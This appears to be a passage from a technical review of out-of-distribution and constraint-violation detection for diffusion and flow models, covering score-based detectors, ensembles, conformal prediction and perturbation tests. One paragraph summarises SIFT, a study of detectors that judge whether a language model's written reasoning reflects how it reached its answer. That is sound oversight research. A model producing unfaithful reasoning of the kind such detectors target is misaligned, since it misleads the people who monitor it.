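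Setting a density threshold therefore always involves choosing a representation, and raw pixels are only one option. A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the representation, because the stretching factor cancels, but it still requires choosing a reference distribution. The objection applies only to densities, since relabelling discrete outputs, such as strings of text, doesn't change their probabilities.

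### Detectors that use the score

Diffusion models give access to the score, and several detectors use it directly. SCOPED, the method of Barkley and colleagues, compares the squared length of the score s(x) with the curvature κ(x), which is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p(x) along each dimension:

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖²/κ(x).

Under standard conditions, the numerator and denominator of T have the same average over samples from p. In the Gaussian example, T(x) = ‖x‖²/3,072, which is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the origin. For other distributions, the equality holds only on average, so Barkley and colleagues only hypothesize that T also identifies individual typical points.

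Calculating κ exactly would take a lot of compute, so SCOPED estimates it from the change in the score along a random direction, which takes about as much compute as one more evaluation of the network. The values of T aren't comparable across datasets, so Barkley and colleagues compute T for a set of familiar images, fit a smooth density h to the results, and assign a new image x the value −log h(T(x)). They do this at two noise levels and keep the higher value.

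Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, test symmetry instead. If mirrored photographs are as likely as the originals, then mirroring a photograph should simply mirror its score. For a transformation g, the method adds noise to the image, computes

‖g⁻¹s(gx) − s(x)‖²,

and averages the result over flips, rotations and one-pixel shifts. A large value means that the network's score breaks the symmetry near this image.

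A network built to respect the symmetry exactly would have a residual of zero for every image, familiar or not. GEPC therefore works only if the network has learned the symmetry better near its training data than elsewhere. Rouzoumka and colleagues expect this because training constrains the score only weakly where data are rare. In that respect, GEPC measures how well training has determined the network's behaviour, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty than to density.

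The table gives AUROCs from the two papers, with the familiar dataset named first in each pair. MSMA is an earlier detector based on the score at several noise levels. DiffPath measures the path a diffusion model takes from an image to noise.

| Detector | Network evaluations | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CelebA, SVHN | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | Average of nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
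| Likelihood | 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.105 | 0.814 | 0.652 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.957 | 0.615 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.910 | 0.590 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.918 |
| SCOPED | about 4 | 0.814 | 0.477 | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.892 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.842 | 0.554 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.908 |

All four alternatives are far better than likelihood on average, but the two newest don't beat MSMA. SCOPED's main advantage is that it needs little computation. None of the detectors does much better than chance at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. When Barkley and colleagues pick the best noise level for that pair in hindsight, SCOPED's AUROC rises from 0.477 to 0.768. The score can therefore help separate the two datasets, but a developer who doesn't know the shift in advance wouldn't know which noise level to use.

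All of these detectors use a diffusion model trained on CelebA. In the CIFAR-10 columns, the model was trained on neither dataset, so "familiar" means similar to the images used for calibration. Only the CelebA columns test whether a model can detect images unlike its own training data. The results there are much better, though telling faces from house numbers is an easy task.

### Different representations for different shifts

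If every density depends on a choice of representation, a detector can use several representations. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) uses three pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector. CLIP learned to match images with text, DINOv2 captures fine differences in content, and ResNet-50 is sensitive to texture. Diffusion models estimate the density of each encoder's vectors for CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for each encoder on its own, using rescaled vectors.

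| Encoder | SVHN (new domain) | CIFAR-100 (new categories) | CIFAR-10C (blur, noise and other corruptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

Unlike the detectors in the previous table, DINOv2 separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well, but it barely detects corruption. Encoders like DINOv2 learned from different and much larger image collections, so they use information that a generator trained on CIFAR-10 lacks.

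Bhuyan combines the likelihoods by converting each into a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images that score lower, and keeping the smallest. At a given threshold, this catches any image that at least one encoder would flag, but it also accumulates false alarms. Three independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together flag about 14% of familiar images, so Bhuyan sets the threshold on the combined score. The method reaches an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all three shifts and on a fourth dataset of textures.

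Which encoder has the smallest p-value also hints at the kind of shift, but the hint is ambiguous because CLIP responds to corruption as well as to new domains. Developers can learn more before deployment by blurring familiar images or adding noise to them and measuring how far the log likelihood falls. Ranking six density models, two per encoder, by the size of this fall gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on CIFAR-10C. The fall was 4,171 for ResNet-50 with rescaled vectors and 81 for DINOv2.

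### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

DINOv2's failure to detect blur matters only if the generator handles blurred inputs badly. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag a request for 270 degrees when the circle model's output was correct, and would pass a request for 90 degrees when the output was wrong or off the circle.

Suppose a model fails on 13% of familiar inputs and 50% of new ones, the invented rates used earlier. Suppose also that a detector separates the two kinds of input perfectly and users submit equal numbers of each. Half of the flagged outputs would be correct, and 13% of the unflagged ones would be wrong. The detector's AUROC would be 1 for detecting shift but only 0.71 for detecting failure.

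Detectors can also flag differences that may not matter for the task. Barkley and colleagues report that, in tests on simulated robots, SCOPED perfectly separated data from different control policies, including policies trained on the same task with different random seeds. The distributions did differ, but that alone is no reason to expect worse performance. The next section covers disagreement among separately trained models, which is meant to track the model's errors more closely.

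### Whether the detectors would notice a broken rule

Most of these detectors score a finished image, so a developer could apply them to a generator's outputs to look for constraint violations. The Gaussian example suggests that they would miss small ones. Suppose a rule concerns a single direction out of 3,072, and an output is five standard deviations off in that direction but otherwise typical. Its ‖x‖² is about 24 higher than usual, which lowers the log density by 12 nats, compared with a normal spread of 39. SCOPED's T rises by 0.008, compared with a normal spread of 0.026. A checker that measured that one direction would detect the violation almost perfectly, but a likelihood threshold would have an AUROC of about 0.59, and SCOPED or a typicality test could do little better because they depend on the same ‖x‖².

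A generator's own density may also fail to identify its invalid outputs, because the outputs are samples from that density and nearly all of them lie in its typical set, valid or not. Illegal chessboards, for example, are typical outputs of the diffusion model that produced them 71% of the time. A test calibrated on real boards would catch them only if their likelihoods differed from those of legal boards.

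GEPC does not directly check most rules either. A hand with six fingers still has six when mirrored, so the residual need not rise unless the network has learned the score poorly around such images. Rouzoumka and colleagues show that maps of the residual can locate ships in radar images of the sea, which suggests that the maps might also reveal local defects. They did not test the maps on broken rules. Encoders may discard the violation. DINOv2 responds little to blur and noise, so its vector may barely change when a shadow is a pixel too long.

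### Scoring the input and the prediction together

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, try to predict errors by including the model's answer in the density. Their prediction models return a single output for each input, such as the later state of a wave given its initial state. A separate diffusion model learns the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs from the same training pairs. For a new input c with prediction x̂, the score is

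log p(c, x̂) = log p(c) + log p(x̂ | c).

The first term is low for unfamiliar inputs. The second is low when the prediction doesn't fit the input, and it can be computed without knowing the correct answer. The table shows what an ideal version of each check would do for the circle model.

| Request and output | Input density | Constraint check | Joint density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90°, (0, 1), correct | Passes | Passes | Passes |
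| 90°, (1, 0), valid but wrong | Passes | Passes | Flags |
| 90°, (0, 1.2), violating | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| 270°, (0, −1), correct | Flags | Passes | Flags |
| 270°, (0, 1), valid but wrong | Flags | Passes | Flags |

The joint density is most useful in the second row, where the input is familiar and the output is valid but wrong for that input. At 270 degrees, it can't distinguish the correct output from the wrong one because the training set contains no pairs near either.

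Raonić and colleagues justify the score with a heuristic. If training leaves large errors only where data are scarce, so that error times density is roughly constant, then log error should fall as log density rises. They set the threshold 1.5 standard deviations below the median score, using 32 training samples. If the scores were normally distributed, this would flag about 7% of familiar cases. To evaluate the threshold, they call an error large if it exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on those 32 samples. They then check whether the score mistakenly passes cases with large errors or flags cases with small ones.

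In the wave experiment, the test set included initial states with more frequencies, or with high frequencies that faded more slowly, than any in training. Predictions with low joint likelihood had larger errors. The relation held for four network architectures, all scored by the same diffusion model, and became clearer as that model trained for longer, up to 500 epochs. The method flagged many more test cases when its threshold was set from 4 samples instead of 32.

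This experiment was an easy test for a likelihood score because the unfamiliar waves were rougher than the familiar ones. Under the entropy explanation, complex data receive low likelihoods whether or not the predictions are wrong. Rough waves may also be harder for any network to predict. A harder test would use unfamiliar inputs that are simpler than the training data, as when the CIFAR-10 models failed. Raonić and colleagues come closer to this with simulations of fluid flow. They trained on different datasets in turn, tested on the others, and found that detection worked across them. Swapping the datasets makes it less likely that complexity alone explains the results.

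The joint density still adds up contributions from every input and output value. If a prediction slightly violates conservation of mass, its density could therefore stay within the normal spread, like that of the five-standard-deviation error in the Gaussian example, even though summing the mass over the grid would immediately reveal the violation.

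## What uncertainty estimates reveal about each source

If we train two models on the same examples but start them from different random weights, they should give similar outputs wherever the examples determine the answer. Elsewhere they may differ, and a developer can treat their disagreement as a warning even when both outputs look normal.

Disagreement between models in an ensemble reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data we collect. A request for a picture of a dog has high aleatoric uncertainty because many different pictures would be correct. Asking the circle model for the point at 270 degrees involves only epistemic uncertainty, because just one point is correct.

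### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of M models trained separately on the same data. For an input c, model i gives output x the probability pᵢ(x | c), and p̄ is the average of the M distributions. The entropy H[p] = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) measures how spread out a distribution is. The standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

H[p̄(x | c)] − (1/M) Σᵢ H[pᵢ(x | c)].

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty within each model, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The difference is zero if the models are identical and can't exceed ln M.

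Suppose two circle models are given c = 270 degrees. One has learned (cos c, sin c) and always returns (0, −1), while the other has learned (cos c, |sin c|) and always returns (0, 1). Each model has zero entropy. Their average gives each point a probability of one half, so its entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the uncertainty estimate is the maximum for two models. Both outputs would pass a constraint check because both points lie on the circle.

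Now suppose both models put 30% of their probability on the same invalid output and 70% on the same valid one. Their average is the same as each model's distribution, so both terms are 0.61 and the difference is 0, even though the violation rate is 0.3. The formula counts all of the 0.61 as aleatoric uncertainty, although the invalid output is never a correct answer. More training data might remove the violation, as it removed some of the numbers that Aithal and colleagues found between modes. If it did, the uncertainty would be epistemic by the verbal definition.

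If the two models instead put the 30% on different invalid outputs, the difference is 0.3 ln 2 ≈ 0.21. Disagreement can therefore reveal violations that arise by chance in one training run, but not violations that all members share. Shared violations are probably common, because neural networks tend to smooth the score between modes.

Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer to an unfamiliar input. If both circle models had learned the rule with |sin c|, they would agree on (0, 1) at 270 degrees. Two separately trained copies of Kang and colleagues' video model would probably both turn blue balls into blue squares. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that the input is familiar or that the output is valid, although high disagreement is good evidence that the data don't determine the output.

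### Estimating disagreement in diffusion and flow models

We can't add up the entropy formula over every possible image or robot movement. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, replace it with an upper bound, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of models. For flow matching, they show that this divergence depends only on the two velocity fields u₁ and u₂:

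KL(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁(x_s) − u₂(x_s)‖² ds.

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished output). In practice, the first model generates outputs, both models' velocities are evaluated at its intermediate states x_s, and the weighted squared differences between the two velocities are added up. The weight is 1 halfway through generation and 9 at s = 0.9, so differences late in generation count most.

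The bound can be very loose. If two models produce narrow Gaussians with standard deviation 0.1 around (0, 1) and (0, −1), the divergence between them is 2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 200, while the entropy formula gives about ln 2. The bound is therefore more useful for ranking inputs than for measuring the amount of uncertainty.

Römer and colleagues report that their score was 8 percentage points more accurate overall than existing methods at detecting robot failures. They also point out that a shift in the robot's observations does not reliably mean it is about to fail. Disagreement may track errors better than novelty does, but their test doesn't separate constraint violations from other failures.

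Training several large models is expensive, so *EMoE* (2025) compares expert networks within one text-to-image system. It gives them the same starting noise so that differences between their internal states come from the experts.

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from only one trained network. It uses a Laplace approximation, which treats the weights as random, with a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. The Gaussian is wider in directions where changing the weights would do less to worsen the fit to the training data.

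One denoising step computes

xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ − bₜε(xₜ) + new noise,

where ε(xₜ) is the network's estimate of the noise in xₜ. The new noise is the aleatoric part of the step's variance. The epistemic part is bₜ²JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights and J is the derivative of the network's output with respect to them. Gupta and colleagues add up the epistemic parts over all steps. Since Σ is far too big to compute for a large network, they use a random sample of weights from all layers. An earlier shortcut considers only the last layer, which they argue understates the uncertainty.

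The test used a diffusion model trained on nine clusters of points in a square grid. Two earlier methods gave low uncertainty to invalid samples between the clusters, but the new one gave them high uncertainty. This is consistent with the example of two models with a shared 30% violation rate. The training loss hardly constrains the score in the gaps, so weights that fit the data about equally well can disagree there, and only violations that occur under all plausible weights go undetected. The model took no input, so an unfamiliar input can't have caused its high uncertainty. High epistemic uncertainty alone therefore doesn't establish that an input is unfamiliar.

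The calculation also ignores how the network responds to a displaced xₜ, because it carries earlier variance forward by multiplying it by aₜ². Between modes, that response greatly amplifies small displacements, so the method could understate the uncertainty of samples stranded there.

Another option that takes little compute is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network on each run. The uncertainty estimate is how much the output varies between runs. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) recommends dropout as a lightweight and effective estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues object that it tends not to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty clearly. Flow matching has received less attention than diffusion, and *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) calls uncertainty estimation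 for it underexplored.

### Spread within a single model

The easiest estimate to compute is the spread between several samples for the same input. *Uncertainty-Aware Crack Growth Forecasting via Conditional Denoising Diffusion Models for Phase-Field Fracture* (2026) uses one diffusion model to predict how cracks grow through a material. It draws several predictions for the same conditions and maps their standard deviation at each pixel. The map stabilised beyond about ten samples.

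The spread of a single model's samples can't show whether another model would disagree. A circle model that always returns the wrong point, (0, 1), at 270 degrees has no spread, while a good image model has a wide spread for "a dog" even if every picture is correct. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) notes that standard diffusion models generally give no access to epistemic uncertainty.

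*Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) estimates uncertainty in flow matching without repeated sampling. At each intermediate state, many finished outputs are still possible, and the paper shows that their covariance equals the derivative of the learned velocity field, up to a known scaling. A similar identity holds for diffusion models, but score smoothing makes it unreliable between modes.

In the earlier example with clean values of −1 and 1, the variance at the midpoint is σ² times the slope of the estimated clean value. The exact slope there is 1/σ², which gives the correct variance of 1 for two equally likely values. The smoothed network has a slope of 3, which gives a variance of only 0.03 at σ = 0.1. The estimated variance is therefore close to zero where the network leaves samples between the two clean values.

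A common way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. If half of the answers are "Paris" and half are "It is Paris", the entropy over wordings is ln 2, but the entropy over meanings is 0. The entropy over meanings is also 0 if the model gives the same false answer every time. Römer and colleagues say that uncertainty methods for autoregressive models mainly measure aleatoric uncertainty.

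### Variance along the denoising trajectory

A diffusion model estimates the finished output at every step. Aithal and colleagues measure how much this estimate, x̂₀, still changes within a chosen window of steps:

V = average over the window of (x̂₀(t) − mean of x̂₀)².

The smoothed network shows why V should be high for a stranded sample. At σ = 0.1, a sample at x = 0.05 has an estimated clean value of 0.15. By σ = 0.05, the sample has moved to x = 0.2 and its estimate has risen to 0.6. A sample that has reached the mode at 1 keeps an estimate of 1, so its V is zero.

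The table shows how well a threshold on V separated valid from invalid samples.

| Data | Invalid samples removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points from a grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Images of simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

At these rates, filtering would reduce the violation rate for shapes from about 5% to about 0.3%, but half of the discarded images would be valid. For hands, 8 of the 40 invalid images would remain among the 79 accepted, a violation rate of about 10%.

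The models in the table took no input, so V detected violations that shift could not have caused. V may not respond to shift at all. If the circle model settles on (0, 1) early in the process for a request of 270 degrees, V will be low even though the point is wrong. The best window of steps for computing V depends on the data. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 or 20 steps for the clusters, but a much earlier window for the shapes, which took form long before the end.

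### Uncertainty that rises too little under shift

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) measures how three kinds of uncertainty estimate respond to unfamiliar inputs. The models it studies are surrogates, which are fast substitutes for engineering simulations, not generative models. They predict the pressure and friction that air exerts on a car body. Each shape has exactly one correct answer, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

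The models were trained on fastbacks, which have a sloping rear, and tested on notchbacks, whose rear is fairly similar, and estatebacks, whose rear is much blunter. The three uncertainty methods were a five-member ensemble, dropout, and a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's epistemic uncertainty depends on distance from learned reference points in the network's feature space, and its total uncertainty also includes a learned estimate of the remaining error. The AUROCs below measure how well each estimate distinguished the new body styles from fastbacks. The last two columns compare pressure predictions on estatebacks with those on fastbacks.

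| Estimate | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estatebacks | Rise in error | Rise in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, epistemic | 0.452 | 0.684 | 23.5% | 3.8% |
| Gaussian process, total | 0.514 | 0.719 | 23.5% | 3.9% |
| Dropout | 0.451 | 0.650 | 18.3% | 2.9% |
| Ensemble | 0.562 | 0.883 | 34.6% | 10.8% |

None of the estimates clearly beat chance at detecting notchbacks, but this matters little in practice because the pressure error rose by only 4% to 5%. Estatebacks are the more serious case. The ensemble detected them fairly well, but its uncertainty rose by less than a third as much as its error. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can be good even when the uncertainty is far too low.

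Tangsali and colleagues explain how each method can miss a shift. Ensemble members that converge on similar solutions produce narrow uncertainty estimates around a shared error. A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate does not rise if the network maps an unfamiliar shape to features that are common in training.

The estimates also missed errors on familiar inputs. Tangsali and colleagues tested a Gaussian-process model of simulated car crashes on seven held-out designs from within the training range. Its error was 3.5 times as large on two of them as on the other five, but its uncertainty was practically the same for both groups. Seven designs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a good prediction, even without distribution shift.

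### Calibration and conformal prediction

Developers can correct uncertainty estimates that are too low on familiar inputs by rescaling them to match the errors on held-out data. Tangsali and colleagues rescaled the car ensemble's estimates using held-out fastbacks. Its 95% intervals then covered 94.7% of the correct values on both new body styles, so calibration can hold under a moderate shift.

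Rescaling the uncertainty estimates worked much less well for aircraft wing sections at angles to the airflow outside the training range. After calibration on familiar angles, the typical error was 4.7 times the predicted standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. If the scaled errors were normally distributed, intervals meant to cover 95% of the correct values would cover about 33% for the Gaussian process and 66% for dropout. Dropout seems to do better partly because its predictions were already poor at familiar angles. Rescaling multiplies the uncertainty by the same factor everywhere, so it can't correct estimates that rise too slowly outside the training range.

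Conformal prediction gives a formal guarantee without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. For the circle model, we could measure its errors on 99 held-out requests, take the 95th smallest error r, and draw a disc of radius r around each new output. If a new request is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The disc therefore has at least a 95% probability of containing the correct point.

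Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If 10% of requests are for 270 degrees and the model always returns (0, 1) for them, a small disc never contains the correct point on those requests. If coverage stays at 95% on the rest, overall coverage falls to 85.5%. The developer would not notice the drop without the correct answers.

The guarantee doesn't cover validity either, because every disc could contain the correct point while every output lay slightly off the circle. Tangsali and colleagues did not test any conformal method, but they mention some that instead calibrate how far a prediction departs from the governing equations, which addresses constraint violations more directly.

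### Realism and faithfulness

Demirel and colleagues add their separate scores for realism and for agreement with the request into a single trust score. Both terms use an encoder's vector y for the image, rescaled to length 1. The realism term starts from a distance that takes the variability of the real training images into account:

E(y) = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of their vectors. Subtracting the average E of real images and dividing by its standard deviation gives R.

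The faithfulness term compares the image with the average vector for each value of an attribute, such as faces with and without glasses. The margin for an attribute is the squared distance to the requested value's average minus the squared distance to the nearest alternative's average, again adjusted for variability. If glasses were requested and these squared distances are 10 and 30, the margin is −20, so the image is closer to the requested value. F is the average of the margins over the attributes, after they are standardised in the same way as E. The trust score is T = R + F, and a higher score means less trust.

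Comparing attributes fairly requires what Demirel and colleagues call reference coverage. The training data must include a reference combination and, for every other attribute value, a combination that differs from the reference only in that value. The five combinations in their face experiment are the minimum for four yes-or-no attributes. If every face in the data had either none of the attributes or all four, nobody could tell which attribute caused which difference.

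Demirel and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of real images would pass. For faces with unseen combinations of attributes, the accepted images were 39% to 44% closer to real ones than a random selection was, as measured by a standard distance between sets of images. For microscope images of cells, where the attributes are the cell type and a genetic treatment, they were 39% to 42% closer.

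The encoder used for this distance also supplied the features for some of the trust scores, so a more independent check measured the cells' shape and texture. For combinations absent from training, accepted images had 18% to 29% less excess distance from real cells than random images did, though for one of the three generators the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

R does not check whether a sample satisfies the constraint, as the circle example shows, so we cannot treat R as the detector of constraint violations and F as the detector of the effects of shift. The table gives E for the circle's coordinates, without an encoder or rescaling, assuming the training angles are spread evenly from 0 to 180 degrees.

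| Point | On the circle? | E |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.64), the mean of the training points | No | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Yes | 1.4 |
| (0, 1.2) | No | 3.4 |
| (1, 0) | Yes | 6.3 |
| (0, −1) | Yes | 28.3 |

An invalid point gets the best score, and the correct answer for 270 degrees gets the worst. An encoder may place real images more conveniently, but R still measures how typical an output is of the training data, and a typical output can break a rule. F doesn't identify shift either, because the circle model can return (1, 0) for the familiar request of 90 degrees, which is unfaithful without any shift.

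The experiments are also evidence against a one-to-one match. The table gives acceptance rates for generators trained on all combinations and for generators trained with some combinations held out. For the latter, the last two columns give each term's rank correlation with poor image quality across combinations.

| Images | Accepted, all in training | Accepted, some held out | Correlation, realism | Correlation, faithfulness |
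|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 85–88% | 55–59% | 0.69–0.76 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Cells | 15–22% | 4–6% | 0.86–0.88 | 0.68–0.75 |

Withholding combinations lowered acceptance in both datasets, so the score responds to shift. But the score also rejected about 80% of the cell images from generators that had seen every combination, and unseen combinations can't explain those rejections. This kind of shift mainly affected faithfulness for faces and realism for cells. Demirel and colleagues attribute the cell result to images drifting away from the real data under unseen treatments. A high R or F can therefore indicate what is wrong with an output, but a developer still has to compare outputs for familiar and new requests to find out whether shift caused it.

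The score also depends on the encoder. With features from OpenPhenom, an encoder made for microscope images, the score's correlation with image quality was only about 0.05. OpenPhenom's features are good enough to classify cells, but most of their variation is unrelated to the cell type or the treatment, which makes distances between images misleading.

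## Perturbation tests that separate the two sources

A perturbation test deliberately changes an input, an output or the model, and compares the response with a prediction. It can reveal causes of failure that a developer can't see in ordinary use. For example, a circle model that returns (0, 1) for every request looks correct at 90 degrees, however many samples we draw there. Changing the request to 60 degrees exposes the error, because the correct point is then (0.5, 0.87).

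A low violation rate in ordinary use can be just as misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, regardless of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. But in a position where one column is full, it will pick that column one time in seven.

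Ordinary use also mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty. In a test, a developer can change the familiarity of a request and hold its difficulty fixed.

### Five tests and their predicted outcomes

The table gives the expected results for a sound model, a model that breaks the constraint on all kinds of input, and a model that fails because of a gap in its training data.

| Test | Sound model | Breaks the constraint everywhere | Lacks data on new inputs |
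|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same request | Almost all samples are valid and correct | Some samples are invalid, even on familiar requests | Failures are rare on familiar requests and common on new ones |
| Make a new request familiar, with the same constraint and difficulty | No change | Same violation rate | Fewer failures |
| Make an answer-preserving edit | Same answers | Same answers, same violation rate | Different answers if the edit makes the request less familiar |
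| Make an answer-changing edit | New correct answers | New correct answers, same violation rate | Old or familiar answers often persist |
| Repair the constraint in the output | Almost nothing to repair | Most repaired outputs are correct | Most repaired outputs are still wrong |

A real model can have both faults, and most of these results have other explanations, so the tests work best together. The examples below use the invented failure rates from earlier. At 90 degrees, 8% of the circle model's outputs violate the constraint and 5% are valid but wrong. At 270 degrees, the rates are 20% and 30%.

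### Repeating the same request

Two samples for the same request can differ without any edit. If the circle model fails on 13% of samples at 90 degrees, a developer who draws one sample before an edit and one after it will see a success turn into a failure, or the reverse, in about 23% of cases (2 × 0.13 × 0.87), even if the edit has no effect.

Comparing rates over many samples avoids this mistake. The violation rate is 12 percentage points higher at 270 degrees than at 90. The standard error of this difference is about 5 points with 100 samples per request, so the rise is probably real. With ten samples per request, the standard error would be about 15 points, and the rise could easily be noise.

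Repeated samples also show whether violations occur on familiar requests, where shift can't be the cause. They don't explain why violations are more common at 270 degrees, and they don't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) found in *SIFT* that noise can account for most of an apparent effect of shift. They studied detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They edited the reasoning in some ways that should leave the detector's verdict unchanged, such as paraphrasing, and in others that should reverse it. They had predicted that shift would account for a rate of contradictory verdicts above 0.25, but the rate was only 0.050 for an existing detector and 0.074 for their own. More than 80% of the instability came from changing the random seed, so without repeated runs they could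 have attributed all of it to shift.

The 80% figure applies to detectors of unfaithful reasoning, and the share could be quite different for a model that generates images or molecules. Shift still hurt performance, with every existing detector losing at least 0.15 in AUROC when Mohammad and colleagues tested it on new domains, models or languages.

### Making a new request familiar

The cleanest way to change familiarity is to change the training set while keeping the request fixed. Suppose a developer trains a second circle model on the same number of examples, spread over all 360 degrees. At 270 degrees, 8% of its outputs violate the constraint and 5% are valid but wrong. Both models receive the same request, with the same constraint and difficulty. The gap in the first model's training data therefore explains its additional 12 percentage points of violations and 25 points of valid but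 wrong outputs, but not the 8% of violations that remain in the second model.

Two training runs can differ by chance, so the developer should train several copies on each dataset. Even then, the result doesn't show which feature of the missing examples mattered. If retraining a large model costs too much, the developer has to compare new requests with familiar ones of similar difficulty instead. That comparison depends on how well the two sets match.

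### Editing the input

Angles of 270 and −90 degrees specify the same point, so swapping one for the other in a request is an answer-preserving edit. Suppose a model always returns (0, 1) for 270 degrees and (1, 0) for −90. Both points lie on the circle, and repeated samples show no variation, but at least one answer must be wrong. The developer can tell this without knowing the correct point, which makes such edits useful where correct answers are hard to obtain.

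Agreement between the two outputs is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned the rule (cos c, |sin c|) returns (0, 1) for both requests and passes the test with a wrong answer.

If the answers change, the cause depends on how well the training set covers the edited request. Suppose the training set gives half of its angles in degrees and half in turns, and includes 90 degrees in both forms but neither 270 nor −90 degrees. If the model handles "90 degrees" well and "0.25 turns" badly, missing examples are not the reason. A disagreement between its answers for 270 and −90 degrees, which are the same angle, could come from distribution shift.

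A model that returns (0, 1) for every request passes every test that edits the request without changing the answer, so developers also need edits that change the answer. Changing 90 degrees to 60 does this while keeping the request familiar. If most outputs stay at (0, 1), the model isn't using the angle, and distribution shift can't be the reason.

Suppose the model follows that edit, but 30% of its outputs stay at (0, 1) when the request changes from 90 to 270 degrees. A constraint check would accept all of those outputs. The two edits suggest that the model uses the angle inside its training range but only partly outside it. They don't rule out that 270 degrees is harder, which the retrained model would help settle.

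Both kinds of edit require knowing what should happen to the correct output. A formula gives this for the circle, but a video may require a physics simulation. Researchers also mutate the binding sites of proteins and perturb the measurements used to produce medical images, as later sections describe.

### Repairing the output

In the last test, the developer replaces each violating output with the nearest valid one, a step called projection, and measures correctness again. The point (0, 1.2) becomes (0, 1), which is correct for 90 degrees. For 270 degrees, the point (−1, −1.57) becomes about (−0.54, −0.84), which is 32 degrees away from the correct point.

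Suppose that at 90 degrees, 8 of every 100 outputs violate the constraint, and 7 of those become correct. The failure rate falls from 13% to 6%, so most of the violations were small errors in otherwise correct answers. Suppose also that at 270 degrees, 20 of every 100 outputs violate the constraint, and 4 of those become correct. The failure rate falls only from 50% to 46%, because most of the violating outputs were also wrong in a way that the constraint doesn't cover.

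A successful repair doesn't identify the original cause. Repair moves the point (0, −0.5) to (0, −1), the correct answer for 270 degrees, even if a lack of training examples caused it to miss the circle. The result measures how much a violation matters for correctness, but the developer still needs the familiarity test to find the cause.

### Displacing a finished output

Diffusion models allow a finer test, in which we move a finished output a short distance, add a little noise, and let the model denoise it again. On the circle, we can move the point in the normal or the tangent direction.

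If a request has one correct point x*, the exact score at noise level σ is −(x − x*)/σ². A deterministic sampler that follows this score shrinks a displacement in any direction in proportion to σ, so a displacement of 0.1 at σ = 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 at σ = 0.01. If the model has learned the circle but not which point on it the request calls for, its score has only a radial component, about (1 − r)/σ². The sampler then shrinks a normal displacement in the same way but leaves a tangent displacement unchanged.

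The table gives the average displacement that remains after many repeats, so that the added noise cancels.

| What the model has learned for this request | Normal displacement left | Tangent displacement left |
|---|---|---|
| The correct point | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The circle, but not the point | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The direction from the centre, but not the radius | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If the circle model matches the first row at 90 degrees and the second at 270, it has learned the constraint well enough to apply it to the new request, but it has not learned the right position on the circle. If it matches the third row at 90 degrees, it has failed to learn the constraint for a familiar request. The second row's pattern is probably more common than the third's, since Chandramoorthy and de Clercq found that errors in the score mostly move samples along the data.

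The test measures how stable a model's answer is, and a stable answer can be wrong. A model that always returns (0, 1) for 270 degrees will pull a displaced point back to (0, 1) from both directions. The displacement should be no larger than the noise. At σ = 0.1, many training examples lie about 0.1 from a clean point, so the network has been trained on such positions, but a displacement of 1 would move the point to a position unlike those in training.

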